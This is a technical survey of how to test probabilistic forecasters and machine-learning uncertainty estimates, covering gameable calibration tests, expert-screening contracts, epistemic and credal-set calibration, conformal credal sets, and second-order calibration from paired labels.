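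This test can take a long time to reject a theory. If the theory is that each swan is white with probability 0.99, n is 299. If the probability is 0.999999, n is about three million, so a forecaster can postpone any rejection as long as it likes by stating probabilities close enough to 1. The tester also has to know what the theory would have predicted after an endless run of white swans, a history that never occurs if the theory is rejected. The test needs such predictions because, as Shmaya (2008) proved, an ignorant forecaster can pass practically any test that uses only the forecasts made along the actual history, even with unlimited data.

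Dekel and Feinberg (2005) built a test that every ignorant forecaster must fail on uncountably many sequences, but they relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni removed that assumption, but they do not claim that their test is likely to catch an ignorant forecaster, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. For any finite list of possible weather processes, an ignorant forecaster can make its chance of passing at least nearly as high as an expert's under every process on the list.

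Limiting the possible truths can make it harder for an ignorant forecaster to pass. Suppose everybody knows that the chance of rain is either 75% every day or 25% every day. The tester asks for one of these numbers on the first day and checks after 100 days whether it rained on more than half of them. An expert almost always passes, while an ignorant forecaster can only guess. The minimax argument does not apply here because a mixture of the two climates is not one of the permitted truths. But if the true chance is 60%, an expert who says so fails before any data is collected, because the test does not allow that answer.

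The limits must also be of the right kind. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) assumes only that the order of the outcomes does not matter. Mixtures of such processes also have this property, and the paper finds that no finite amount of data separates experts from ignorant forecasters, even though the data give the long-run frequencies to any desired accuracy.

The theorem does not guarantee that an ignorant forecaster can find its strategy quickly. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a fast test, due to Fortnow and Vohra, that reads the outcomes as a large number followed by a list of its possible factors. To pass without knowledge, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which computer scientists believe takes too long. This difficulty protects only tests designed to use it. The calibration test remains easy to pass, as the two counters show.

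*Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two forecasters knows the truth, a finite test can identify which one. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) adds that the test may fail if the other forecaster's predictions are close to the expert's. The test compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what happened. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80% on some days and 20% on the others. After about 16 days, an expert who knows which days are which will have given the observed weather 20 times the probability that a constant 50% forecast gave it. But the comparison assumes that one of the two is an expert. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, if no forecaster knows the truth, they can still pass comparative tests designed to select one who does.

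### Paying forecasters who can learn

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) redefine an expert as someone who need not know the probabilities at the start but can learn more about them, for example by running a pilot study before a clinical trial. A charlatan cannot learn more about them. A client offers both types the same contract and observes who accepts.

The contract pays the forecaster u. In return, the forecaster names the outcome it considers least likely and pays a penalty d if that outcome occurs. Suppose a trial succeeds with probability 3/4 under one model and 1/4 under another, and a pilot study points to the right model three times out of four. Let u be 9 and d be 20, and suppose the study costs 1. A charlatan who considers the two models equally likely pays the penalty half the time and expects 9 − 10 = −1, so it declines. An expert with the same initial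 belief runs the study, names the outcome it then considers less likely, and pays the penalty with probability 3/8. It expects 9 − 7.5 − 1 = 0.5, so it accepts.

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that such a contract exists under one main assumption. The experts who are hardest to attract, those who see almost the greatest possible risk of paying the penalty, must each have access to a study that costs at most K and lowers that risk by at least ε, and the client must know K and ε. The client can then make the study worth its cost by setting the penalty above K/ε. If the cost of studies has no known upper limit, no single contract works in every case.

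Every expert accepts the contract, but only charlatans with certain beliefs are guaranteed to decline it. In the example, a charlatan who gives each outcome more than a 45% chance declines, and one who is confident about either outcome accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can be accepted by every expert and declined by every charlatan. If experts cannot learn, every charlatan will accept any contract that all experts accept. Accepting the contract is therefore weak evidence of expertise, and it is evidence about the ability to learn rather than the accuracy of any particular forecast.

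### Which audits are at risk

A forecaster can pass calibration tests without knowledge when outcomes arrive one at a time and later forecasts can respond to them, as with a weather service or a classifier that a hospital updates every week. The betting test for weekly checks is vulnerable too. Suppose the auditor's stake λ depends continuously on the forecast p, and the forecaster knows the rule. If λ is negative or zero at p = 0, the auditor can't win money against a forecast of 0. If λ is positive or zero at p = 1, the auditor can't win money against a forecast of 1. Otherwise λ changes sign between 0 and 1, so the forecaster can choose a p where the stake is zero. With these choices, the auditor's money never grows, whatever the outcomes.

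When a forecaster could pass a calibration test without knowledge, Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend judging expertise by squared error instead of calibration error, because squared error also penalizes giving the same forecast on days with different chances of rain. An auditor can measure how much the forecaster improves on a simple baseline, such as the frequency of rain so far. Failing to beat the baseline does not prove ignorance, because even an expert will fail when there is nothing more to know.

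If a developer freezes a classifier before the auditor draws independent test scans, the classifier cannot use these strategies, because it cannot adjust later predictions to make up for earlier errors. Suppose it assigns 25% or 75% at random to 1,000 scans, half of which need a cast. Among the 500 or so scans with a 25% prediction, about 250 need a cast instead of the predicted 125, a gap of 13 standard deviations.

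Sandroni's theorem does not apply to the frozen classifier because assuming independent draws restricts the possible truths. Without independence, a true expert could fail the test too. Suppose the weather on all 1,000 days comes from one climate, which is equally likely to be the 75% one or the 25% one, and the expert does not know which. If the expert has to make every forecast in advance, the correct probability of rain is 50% for each day, but the share of rainy days will be close to 25% or 75%. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) makes the same point about coherent forecasters who get no feedback. When the order of the events does not matter, they expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

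The auditor has to draw the test scans as independent samples from the population the claim is about, and the developer must not revise the classifier after seeing its score on them. If the classifier changes every week, the hospital can store each version and test it separately on a new random sample of patients whose outcomes were not used to train it.

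## Testing reported distributions and sets of predictions

A calibration test of the mean prediction checks only the mean of a second-order report. If the classifier is frozen and the test scans are independent, an auditor can also group the scans by the whole report, or test whether a reported set of predictions contains a calibrated one. Both tests still use one label per scan.

### Grouping scans by the whole report

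In *Can we trust our models?*, Arthur Hoarau defines epistemic calibration for problems with two labels. A learner is epistemically calibrated if, for every second-order prediction Q that it reports, the share of inputs with label 1 among those that get Q equals the mean of Q.

This is stricter than calibration of the mean, because reports with the same mean can have different spreads. Suppose the reports for 1,000 scans all have a mean of 0.6, but 500 are narrow and 500 are wide. Of the scans with narrow reports, 350 need a cast, and of those with wide reports, 250 do. The overall share is 60%, so the mean passes an ordinary calibration test. But the shares within the two groups are 70% and 50%, each more than four standard deviations from 60%, so the learner is not epistemically calibrated.

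Hoarau proves that if a learner is epistemically calibrated, the spread carries no information about the label beyond the mean. An auditor can check this by comparing narrow and wide reports with the same mean, as in the example. If the label frequencies differ, the developer should use the spread to correct the mean.

### Why the spread cancels

Hoarau also restates the definition in terms of the variance v of Q. The learner is epistemically calibrated exactly when, for every reported Q, the average of (r − φ)² equals v, where φ is a probability drawn at random from Q. Hoarau interprets this as a check that the reported uncertainty matches the real error of the individual predictions.

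The algebra does not support that interpretation. Writing r − φ as (r − m) + (m − φ) and squaring gives

average of (r − φ)² = (r − m)² + v,

because m − φ averages zero. Subtracting v leaves (r − m)², whatever v is. Suppose 70% of the scans with some report need a cast and the report's mean is 0.6:

| Report | Variance v | Average of (0.7 − φ)² | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass at 0.6 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
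| Beta(60, 40) | 0.0024 | 0.0124 | 0.0100 |
| Beta(6, 4) | 0.0218 | 0.0318 | 0.0100 |
| Beta(0.6, 0.4) | 0.1200 | 0.1300 | 0.0100 |

Hoarau's measure of error in the population is the average size of this difference over all inputs. It is therefore a squared calibration error of the mean within groups of inputs that share a complete report. Doubling the variance of every report does not change the error, provided the means stay the same and different reports remain different.

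A developer can even lower the error by hiding the spread. In the example with 500 narrow and 500 wide reports, the error is 0.01. Replacing all 1,000 reports with Beta(6, 4) merges the two groups and reduces the error to zero, though the reports now omit information the learner has.

When nearly every scan gets a different report, each group contains one scan, and r is that scan's true probability θ. The error is then the average of (θ − m)², which includes both the calibration error and the grouping loss. One label per scan cannot determine this quantity without further assumptions. Hoarau's proof that it can be estimated assumes a limit on how fast the label frequency changes with the report.

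### Binning the reports

To estimate the error from data, Hoarau treats an ensemble's predictions for an input as a list of numbers and sorts similar lists into bins with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The expected epistemic calibration error, or EECE, is

Σ (n_b/n) × |average over members of (f_b − c_h)² − v_b|,

where f_b is the share of 1s in bin b, c_h is member h's average prediction there, and v_b is the average reported variance.

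In this estimate the variance cancels completely only if the reports within each bin are nearly identical. Suppose half the scans in a bin get predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 from two networks, and the other half get 0.6 and 0.4. Every scan has a mean prediction of 0.5 and a reported variance of 0.01, but each network's average over the bin is 0.5. If half the scans have label 1, the ensemble is calibrated, yet the bin's error is |0 − 0.01| = 0.01. If 60% of each kind have label 1, the ensemble is miscalibrated, but the error is |0.1² − 0.01| = 0.

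Finer bins would separate the two kinds of scan, but each bin would hold fewer labels. For a calibrated learner with predictions near 0.5, chance alone adds about 0.25/n_b to the squared gap, or 0.005 with 50 labels per bin. Hoarau compared the estimate with the exact error on artificial data, using an ensemble of ten networks and 10,000 test points, and found the best agreement at around 200 bins.

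Coarse bins seem to have affected some of the published results. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, Hoarau trained classifiers to separate one digit from the other nine. One method, based on likelihoods, classified at least 99% of the images correctly and had an ordinary calibration error of 0.01, but its EECE was 0.14. With fine enough bins, the EECE could not exceed the mean squared error of the mean prediction, which could hardly be above 0.02 for such an accurate classifier. This method has no ensemble members, so Hoarau drew artificial ones for each image from a normal distribution with the reported variance. Because the draws were separate for each image, they average out within a bin, and the reported variance makes up most of the score. Hoarau included the method only as an illustration and expected it to do badly.

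The main comparison used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, which Hoarau turned into ten yes-or-no tasks such as "truck or not". Deep ensembles (networks trained from different random starting weights) and two kinds of network that randomly switch off units or connections to vary their predictions had an EECE of at most 0.01 on every task. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.03 or 0.04. If that score came entirely from the squared gap, the forest's typical error would be almost 20 percentage points, but its ordinary calibration error was at most 0.04. Disagreement among its 100 trees within the bins is a likelier explanation. Bayesian logistic regression had the second-worst average among the methods that suit the measure. Hoarau attributes this to its straight decision boundaries, but its EECE was 0.24 on the truck task and rounded to zero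 on the other nine.

In each of these tasks, only a tenth of the images have label 1. A classifier that always reported 10% would have a population error of zero, whatever spread it reported.

On artificial data, the EECE of a random forest fell from 0.07 with ten training examples to 0.007 with more than 50, and rose almost tenfold as Hoarau added noise to the inputs. These trends are sensible, but the identity above explains them without reference to the spread, because the mean prediction gets better with more data and worse with more noise.

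### One fixed mixture of the members

A credal set makes a claim that labels might seem better able to test, since it says that the true distribution is inside. Mortier and colleagues start from the members of an ensemble and allow any weighted average of them, with one set of weights for all inputs. Their null hypothesis is that at least one of these mixtures is calibrated. The test works as follows:

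1. Draw a set of weights at random and form the corresponding mixture.
2. Use consistency resampling to simulate one calibration error for the mixture, as if its predictions were exactly right.
3. Repeat both steps, say 100 times, and record the value that 95% of the errors stay below.
4. Using the real labels, search for the weights with the smallest calibration error.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if even this smallest error is above the recorded value.

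The test tends to be cautious because it compares a minimized error with errors that have not been minimized. Mortier and colleagues checked it on 1,000 artificial data sets, each with 100 inputs, ten classes and ten ensemble members. With binned calibration errors, it mostly rejected true null hypotheses less often than the significance level allows, and it became more cautious for larger sets of predictions. It also had reasonable power to detect when the true distribution lay outside the set. But with a fast version of the kernel calibration error, it rejected true null hypotheses too often.

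They then tested real classifiers on four sets of photographs and two sets of biological sequences. They used two network designs for each photograph set and one for each biological set, which gave ten comparisons per method. The dropout networks in the table randomly switch off a share of their units, and each made ten predictions per input.

| Classifier | Rejections for confidence calibration, out of 10 | Rejections for classwise calibration, out of 10 |
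|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9 | 9 |
| Dropout network, 10% switched off | 6 | 10 |
| Dropout network, 60% switched off | 2 | 9 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 6 |

A classifier can pass the test and still be inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, one of the dropout networks that passed for confidence calibration was right on only 30% of the images, while a single network of the same design failed with an accuracy of 78%. Mortier and colleagues suggest that the higher dropout rate produces larger sets, which include the true distribution. But larger sets also contain more mixtures to search, so they would pass more often in any case.

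Passing the test also does not mean that the mean prediction is calibrated. A deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 passed the test for confidence calibration even though the simple average of its members had a calibration error of 0.168. The mixture the search found had an error of 0.015, but its accuracy was 76%, versus 83% for the simple average. If the developer releases the average, the test result describes a different predictor from the one people will use.

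### Mixtures that vary with the input

Requiring the same weights for every input can lead the test to reject a set that always contains the truth. Suppose half the patients are adults, who need a cast with probability 0.8, and half are children, who need one with probability 0.6. One network predicts 0.8 for adults and 0.2 for children, and another predicts 0.4 for adults and 0.6 for children. The predictions range from 0.4 to 0.8 for adults and from 0.2 to 0.6 for children, so both ranges contain the true probability. But each network predicts 0.5 on average, so every fixed mixture of them does too. Since 70% of patients need a cast, no fixed mixture is calibrated.

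The 2025 calibration test by Jürgens and colleagues therefore lets the weights depend on the input. In the example, putting full weight on the first network for adults and on the second for children gives the true probabilities. More generally, if every set contains the true distribution, some choice of weights reproduces it exactly, and the true distribution is always calibrated. Failing to find a calibrated mixture is evidence that some of the sets don't contain the true distribution.

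The weights now depend on the input, so the auditor has to learn them from labels. Jürgens and colleagues train a small network to predict the weights, using a separate part of the data so that the network doesn't fit noise in the test labels. The network's loss combines a proper loss with a calibration error. Many mixtures may be calibrated, and the proper loss favors the more accurate ones. The auditor then applies the network to the test inputs and checks the resulting predictions with consistency resampling.

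Using separate data creates a new problem, because the test may reject a correct set if the network fails to find a calibrated mixture that exists. In experiments with two labels, two predictors and 400 test inputs, the rate of false rejections was much closer to the chosen level than with the older test, but sometimes exceeded it. A rejection is strictly evidence against the learned mixture, so an auditor should try more than one weighting network before concluding that the sets are wrong.

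Jürgens and colleagues also report that, with most measures of calibration error, their test always detected when the true probability was outside the range by at most five percentage points. It is hard to see how 400 labels could be enough for this, because even a test designed for a gap of exactly 2.5 points near a probability of 0.5 would detect it only about a quarter of the time at the 5% level. This result is therefore not a sound basis for choosing an audit's sample size.

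On real photographs, they tested deep ensembles and dropout networks with two network designs and two measures of calibration error. The test rejected 4 of 12 combinations on CIFAR-10 and 8 of 12 on CIFAR-100. The results depended heavily on the measure. For one deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, the p-value was 1.00 when calibration error was based on log loss and 0.00 when it was based on squared error. The auditor should therefore choose the measure before seeing any results.

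Jürgens and colleagues also ran the second half of the test on the simple average of the members, and the decision was the same in all 24 cases. In these experiments, an auditor would have learned no more from the more elaborate test of the set than from a calibration test of the mean prediction.

### Passing with the base rate

A set of predictions can pass both tests without ever containing the true probability. In the mixed population, every scan is a clear break or a clear non-break, and half of them need a cast. Suppose one network predicts 0.4 for every scan and another predicts 0.6. An equal mixture of the two predicts 0.5 for every scan. This is the base rate (the overall share of label 1), so the mixture is calibrated and the null hypothesis of both tests is true. But the true probability for each scan is either 0 or 1, which is outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

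Weights that vary with the input make this much easier. Suppose the two networks predict 0.3 and 0.6 for half of the scans, chosen at random, and 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. No fixed mixture is calibrated, but putting a weight of two thirds on the second network in the first half and one quarter in the other half gives a prediction of 0.5 everywhere. As long as every set contains the base rate, some choice of weights produces the constant forecast. An appendix by Jürgens and colleagues gives similar examples where the constant forecast is calibrated although the input fully determines the label. They describe calibration as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

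The sets can pass without containing the overall base rate. They pass if the auditor can divide the inputs into groups with different label frequencies so that every set contains its group's frequency. This is why the ranges in the earlier example could pass with 0.8 for adults and 0.6 for children, even if each adult and child had a true probability of 0 or 1.

A well-founded rejection is more informative, but it refutes only the claim that every set contains the truth. Many developers make a weaker claim, such as that 95% of the sets do. Suppose the range is 0.4 to 0.6 for every scan and 61% of a very large sample need a cast. No mixture can predict more than 0.6, so the test rejects. But the 95% claim, as calculated earlier for these ranges, allows a label frequency of up to 0.62, so the auditor has to compare the label frequency with that limit to refute it.

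### Why the size of the sets matters

Enlarging a set can only add mixtures, so it never removes a calibrated one. A developer whose ensemble fails could add two members, one that always predicts a cast with probability 1 and one that always predicts it with probability 0. Every range then runs from 0 to 1, and a suitable mixture of the new members predicts the base rate. With more classes, the developer would need one constant member per class.

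Simpler definitions of calibration for ranges have the same weakness. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls predictions for a finite set of events calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur. For ranges, one can require this number to lie between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6 for each of 100 scans, the ranges are calibrated when between 40 and 60 patients need a cast. A hospital that only has to order enough casts can use such ranges even if each one misses its patient's true probability. But a forecast of 0 to 1 for every patient always passes this check, because the number who need a cast can't be less than zero or more than the number of patients.

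An auditor should report the average width of the ranges next to the test result, and ideally also the result for narrower versions of the same ranges. With more than two classes, the auditor can report the share of all possible distributions that the set contains.

The trade-off between width and coverage also appears when the auditor has many labels for each input. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) introduced *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, and used it to check credal sets on pictures that many people had labeled. They used the distribution of votes for each picture in place of the true distribution and counted how many sets contained it. Methods with higher coverage had larger sets, so ranking by coverage alone would have favored the methods with the least informative sets.

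### Scoring a range

If tests cannot enforce narrow and truthful ranges, a developer might hope to reward them with a score. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, consider a forecaster whose belief is a set of probabilities, such as "the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%". The forecaster reports a set and is scored on one outcome. Singh and colleagues call the score proper if the honest report does at least as well as every other report under each probability in the forecaster's set.

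They prove that no strictly proper score of this kind exists and that a proper one must give every report the same score. For two labels, a short argument shows why:

1. Compare the report "exactly p" with a range that contains p. A forecaster who believes p must expect "exactly p" to do at least as well as the range. A forecaster who believes the range must expect the range to do at least as well if the probability is p. So both reports have the same expected loss at p.
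2. Apply this to the range from 0 to 1. At every p, its expected loss equals that of the report "exactly p", which is the lowest loss available to a forecaster who believes p.
3. Plot the expected loss of the report "exactly q" against the true probability. It is a straight line that touches the line for "0 to 1" at q and never goes below it. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, the two lines must be identical.
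4. The reports "exactly q" and "0 to 1" therefore get the same loss on each label. The first step extends this to all the ranges in between.

This result rules out more than the one for second-order distributions, where a proper loss can still reward a learner for reporting its mean honestly. With a set of predictions, a loss can't reward even an honest report of where the range lies, because honesty would have to be the best policy under every probability in the set at once. According to Singh and colleagues, philosophers and statisticians had proved similar impossibility results since 2012.

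They address this by bringing in the person who will use the forecast. This person chooses a rule for turning a range into a single probability and pays the forecaster according to how well the resulting decision works out. If the forecaster knows the rule, this payment scheme is proper but not strictly proper. For example, if the user always takes the midpoint, the reports "0.4 to 0.6" and "exactly 0.5" earn the same.

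Honest reporting is strictly best if the user picks the rule at random after the report and tells the forecaster only how the draw works. Suppose the user draws a weight w uniformly between 0 and 1, converts a range from l to u into the probability l + w(u − l), and penalizes the squared error. A forecaster who believes "0.4 to 0.6" applies the same weight to its own range, so for w = 0.25 its expected penalty is lowest if the user arrives at 0.45. Only the report "0.4 to 0.6" gives the right probability for every w. Reporting "exactly 0.5" would add 0.0033 to the penalty on average.

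This works only if the forecaster lets the user's random draw decide what it believes, and the labels do not depend on that draw. If half of the scans in a group need a cast, the loss averaged over the labels is lowest when the user arrives at 0.5 for every w, so the range shrinks to the point 0.5. A network trained on this score would collapse to a single prediction, as it does when trained on an ordinary loss averaged over a second-order prediction. The score can elicit an honest range from someone who already has one and accepts the rules, but it does not train a learner to form one. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

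### Conformal credal sets

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without a model of how the data arise. It takes any trained predictor, measures its errors on fresh calibration data, and builds prediction sets large enough to allow for errors of that size. The kind of label in the calibration data determines what the sets cover.

*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) assumes that each calibration input comes with its whole label distribution. Suppose an auditor knows the true probability for each of 99 scans and measures its distance from the classifier's prediction. The 90th smallest distance is 0.12. If a new scan comes from the same population, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. If the classifier predicts 0.5 for the new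 scan, the credal set is 0.38 to 0.62. The guarantee holds on average over scans and may fail for a particular kind of scan.

This does not contradict Barber's theorem, which concerns procedures that use only single labels. Nobody knows the true distributions, so Javanmardi and colleagues replace them with the shares of votes from several annotators. The guarantee then applies to the vote shares. To extend it to the true distribution, they assume that using vote shares changes the distance by less than some ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The auditor then runs the procedure with an error rate of (α − δ)/(1 − δ) instead of α and adds ε to the distance.

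For a scan with a true probability of 0.5 and 100 annotators, the vote share is within about 0.1 of that probability 95% of the time. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the adjusted error rate is about 0.053, and the range grows by a further 0.1 on each side. With one annotator, the vote share is always 0 or 1, so ε must be more than 0.5. Extending a prediction of 0.5 by that much on each side covers every probability from 0 to 1.

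Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on more than 3,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Average coverage of the vote shares met or exceeded the target. They also ran simulations with known probabilities, calibrating with 1, 5, 10 or 100 labels per input. Coverage of the true distribution was sufficient in almost all cases, even with one label, but the allowed distance was larger when there were fewer labels.

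Success with single labels depends on how good the classifier is. Suppose it predicts 0.99 for every scan, but the true probability is always 0.92. The distance from the prediction to the label is 0.01 for the 92% of scans that need a cast and 0.99 for the others. The 90th percentile is therefore 0.01, and the set runs from 0.98 to 1. It contains the label 92% of the time and never contains the true probability. Javanmardi and colleagues say that their finding relies on reasonable assumptions about the noise, and they leave learning credal sets from single labels as an open problem.

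Other conformal methods use single labels and guarantee coverage only for labels. *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (2025) derives a credal set from ordinary conformal prediction. The label set derived from this credal set is the usual conformal set, with the same guarantee. *CREDO* (2026) does something similar for numerical targets, starting with an interval for the noise, widening it to allow for the learner's ignorance, and then adjusting it with conformal prediction until it covers enough observed outcomes.

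The conformal adjustment can hide a learner's mistake about its own ignorance. Suppose the noise interval is 8 to 12 for every input, the learner adds 1 on each side for ignorance, and the conformal step has to add another 2 on each side. The final interval is 5 to 15. If the learner had reported no ignorance, the conformal step would have added 3 on each side, giving the same interval and therefore the same coverage. An auditor who wants to judge the learner's own contribution should look at the intervals before the adjustment, though even then the labels can be used only to test whether those intervals cover outcomes.

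*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* uses a credal set to choose a small set of labels that has a probability of at least, say, 90% under every distribution in the credal set. If the probability of a cast is between 0.92 and 0.97, the label "cast" alone is enough. If the range is 0.85 to 0.97, the label set has to include both labels. When the credal set contains the true distribution, the label set has at least a 90% chance of containing the true label for that particular input, which is a stronger guarantee than the usual 90% on average over inputs. If 95% of the credal sets contain the true distribution, the stronger guarantee holds for at least 95% of inputs.

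| Method | What the calibration data must provide | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Javanmardi and colleagues, basic version | The true label distribution of each input | The true distribution, on average over inputs |
| The same method with vote shares | Several labels per input | The vote shares, or the true distribution if the noise has a known limit |
| *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* | One label per input | The label, on average over inputs |
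| *CREDO* | One outcome per input | The outcome, on average over inputs |
| *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* | Credal sets that already contain the true distribution | The label, for each input whose credal set is valid |

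## Collecting several labels for each input

An auditor can test the size of a reported spread by asking a second doctor to label each scan. Two labels for the same scan agree more often if the true probabilities differ from scan to scan, and the auditor can use the extra agreement to work out how much they differ.

### What pairs of labels reveal

Let θ be the true probability that a scan's label is 1. Two independent labels are both 1 with probability θ². Among scans that get the same prediction, the share of pairs that come out 11 therefore estimates the average of θ², and the share of 1s estimates the average of θ. Hence

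P(11) − P(1)² = average of θ² − (average of θ)² = variance of θ.

Ahdritz and colleagues point out that in the X-ray example, pairs of labels fall evenly over 00, 01, 10 and 11 if every scan is truly 50%, but only on 00 and 11 if every scan is a clear break or a clear non-break. The table adds two cases in between.

| True probabilities in the group | 00 | 01 or 10 | 11 | P(11) − P(1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
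| 0.5 for every scan | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.3 for half, 0.7 for half | 29% | 42% | 29% | 0.04 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.083 |
| 0 for half, 1 for half | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |

Half the share of mixed pairs (01 or 10) equals the average of θ(1−θ), the aleatoric part. In the second row, this is 0.21, and adding the variance of θ, 0.04, gives 0.25.

Pairs of labels for the same input can also distinguish reports with the same mean. The two labels should agree 67% of the time under Beta(1, 1), 50.5% under Beta(50, 50) and 50% under a point mass at 0.5. If θ really follows Beta(1, 1), about 70 pairs give an 80% chance of rejecting Beta(50, 50) at the 5% level.

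Smaller spreads in θ require far more data to detect. When θ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation s, the agreement rate exceeds 50% by twice the variance, so it is 58% for the mix of 30% and 70% scans. About 300 pairs are enough to distinguish this rate from 50% with 80% power. The number of pairs needed is roughly 0.49/s⁴, so halving s requires 16 times as many. A standard deviation of 0.1 requires about 4,900 pairs, and distinguishing Beta(50, 50) from a point mass requires about 80,000.

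### Calibration on pairs

Johnson and colleagues call a learner second-order calibrated if its reported mean and variance equal the mean and variance of the true probabilities among inputs that it treats alike. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of labels drawn independently for the same input. For example, a reported mean of 0.5 and variance of 0.04 imply that both labels are 1 in 0.5² + 0.04 = 29% of pairs. Conversely, with the same mean, a prediction of 29% implies a variance of 0.04. An auditor can therefore treat each pair as a single label with four possible values and apply an ordinary calibration test.

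The equivalence can also be used to train the learner. No loss on single labels is uniquely minimized by reporting the spread honestly, but the data contain pairs of labels, so a loss can score predicted pairs directly. Log loss on pairs is lowest when the network predicts the right pair probabilities, and these determine the variance. With two classes, Johnson and colleagues suggest a network with two outputs, the mean m and the correlation ρ between the labels. The variance is then ρm(1−m), so ρ is the share of the total uncertainty that comes from differences between inputs.

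They describe the method as letting the model cheat. The network predicts one label, then sees an independent label for the same input and predicts again. The variance is

P(1) × [P(1 after seeing a 1) − P(1)].

For the mixed population of clear scans, seeing a 1 raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the mix of 30% and 70% scans, the prediction rises to 0.58 and the variance is 0.04. If every scan has a 50% chance of being labeled 1, seeing another doctor's answer doesn't change the prediction, and the variance is zero. Once the network is trained, a real second label isn't needed, because the network can compute the probability of its own answer with and without that answer as input.

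The same comparison works for long answers. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number." For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, it gave one statement that the digit is seven a probability of 0.2%, and 2.4% after seeing the same statement as the first answer. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.09. If the pair predictions are calibrated, one minus this ratio is an upper limit on the chance that the true process never gives that answer. Here the limit is 91%, which is a weak limit. For digit 236, which the model had learned, most ratios were near 1. Some malformed answers had ratios above 10,000, which a calibrated model could not produce.

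### Results on CIFAR-10H

The main experiment used CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labeled each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. The methods predicted the share of people who would choose each label. Johnson and colleagues evaluated the methods on 5,000 photographs, correcting the squared error for noise in the vote shares. They also created a harder version by scrambling the center of each photograph and splitting each class into three at random. The table gives the average reported variance and the actual squared error, summed over classes, followed by the second-order calibration error. SNGP is a network design that tries to preserve distances between inputs.

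| Method | Original: reported, actual | Calibration error | Harder: reported, actual | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014, 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014, 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Evidential network | 0.053, 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.031, 0.418 | 0.387 |
| SNGP, trained on single labels | 0.005, 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.033, 0.145 | 0.112 |
| Ordinary network, trained on pairs | 0.052, 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134, 0.154 | 0.022 |
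| SNGP, trained on pairs | 0.054, 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153, 0.150 | 0.011 |

The ensemble's reported variance stayed at 0.014 even though its actual error nearly tripled. Comparing the two SNGP rows is especially useful because both networks saw the same labels, but one treated each pair as two separate examples. Training on pairs improved the variance estimates without making the mean prediction less accurate.

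The advantage was less consistent when Johnson and colleagues only scrambled the photographs. In a single run, the ordinary pair network had a calibration error of 0.056, compared with 0.051 for a network that attributed all its uncertainty to ignorance. Attributing everything to ignorance works well when scrambling causes most of the uncertainty. In a separate artificial task, the pair method was also overconfident about inputs outside the range of its training data, so calibration on one population of inputs does not guarantee calibration on another.

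### Ranges that assume nothing about the truth

If the pair predictions are calibrated, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the true probability lies within √(V/β) of the mean for at least a share 1 − β of inputs, where V is the variance. These ranges are wide. For 95% coverage, a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a range of about 0.09 on either side of the mean, and a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a range that covers the whole scale from 0 to 1.

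Johnson and colleagues also give a version that does not require the learner to be calibrated. For a fresh set of pairs, the auditor computes

(y₁ − m)(y₂ − m) / max(V, ε),

where y₁ and y₂ are the labels, m and V are the reported mean and variance, and ε is a small floor chosen in advance. For each input, the numerator averages (θ − m)², the squared error that nobody can observe directly. The auditor finds an upper confidence limit γ for the average ratio and uses the range m ± √(γ max(V, ε)/β).

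Suppose every scan has a true probability of 0.5, and the learner always reports a mean of 0.5 and the same variance. The numerator is 0.25 when a scan's two labels agree and −0.25 when they differ. With 100,000 pairs, about half of which agree, the 95% upper limit for the numerator's average is about 0.0019. For β = 0.1, the range runs from 0.36 to 0.64, a width of 0.28, and covers a new scan's θ with an overall probability of at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%. With single labels, Barber's theorem implies that the same coverage requires an average width of at least 0.855.

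A smaller ε allows narrower ranges where the learner is confident, but it can make γ very large if the reported variances are too small. A large ε makes the range equally wide for every input. In either case, the guarantee holds only on average over inputs.

### More than two labels

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from the variance to the whole distribution. A learner is higher-order calibrated if each second-order prediction matches the distribution of true probabilities among the inputs that receive it. The researchers approximate this by collecting k labels for each input, called a snapshot, and comparing the predicted distribution of label proportions with the observed one.

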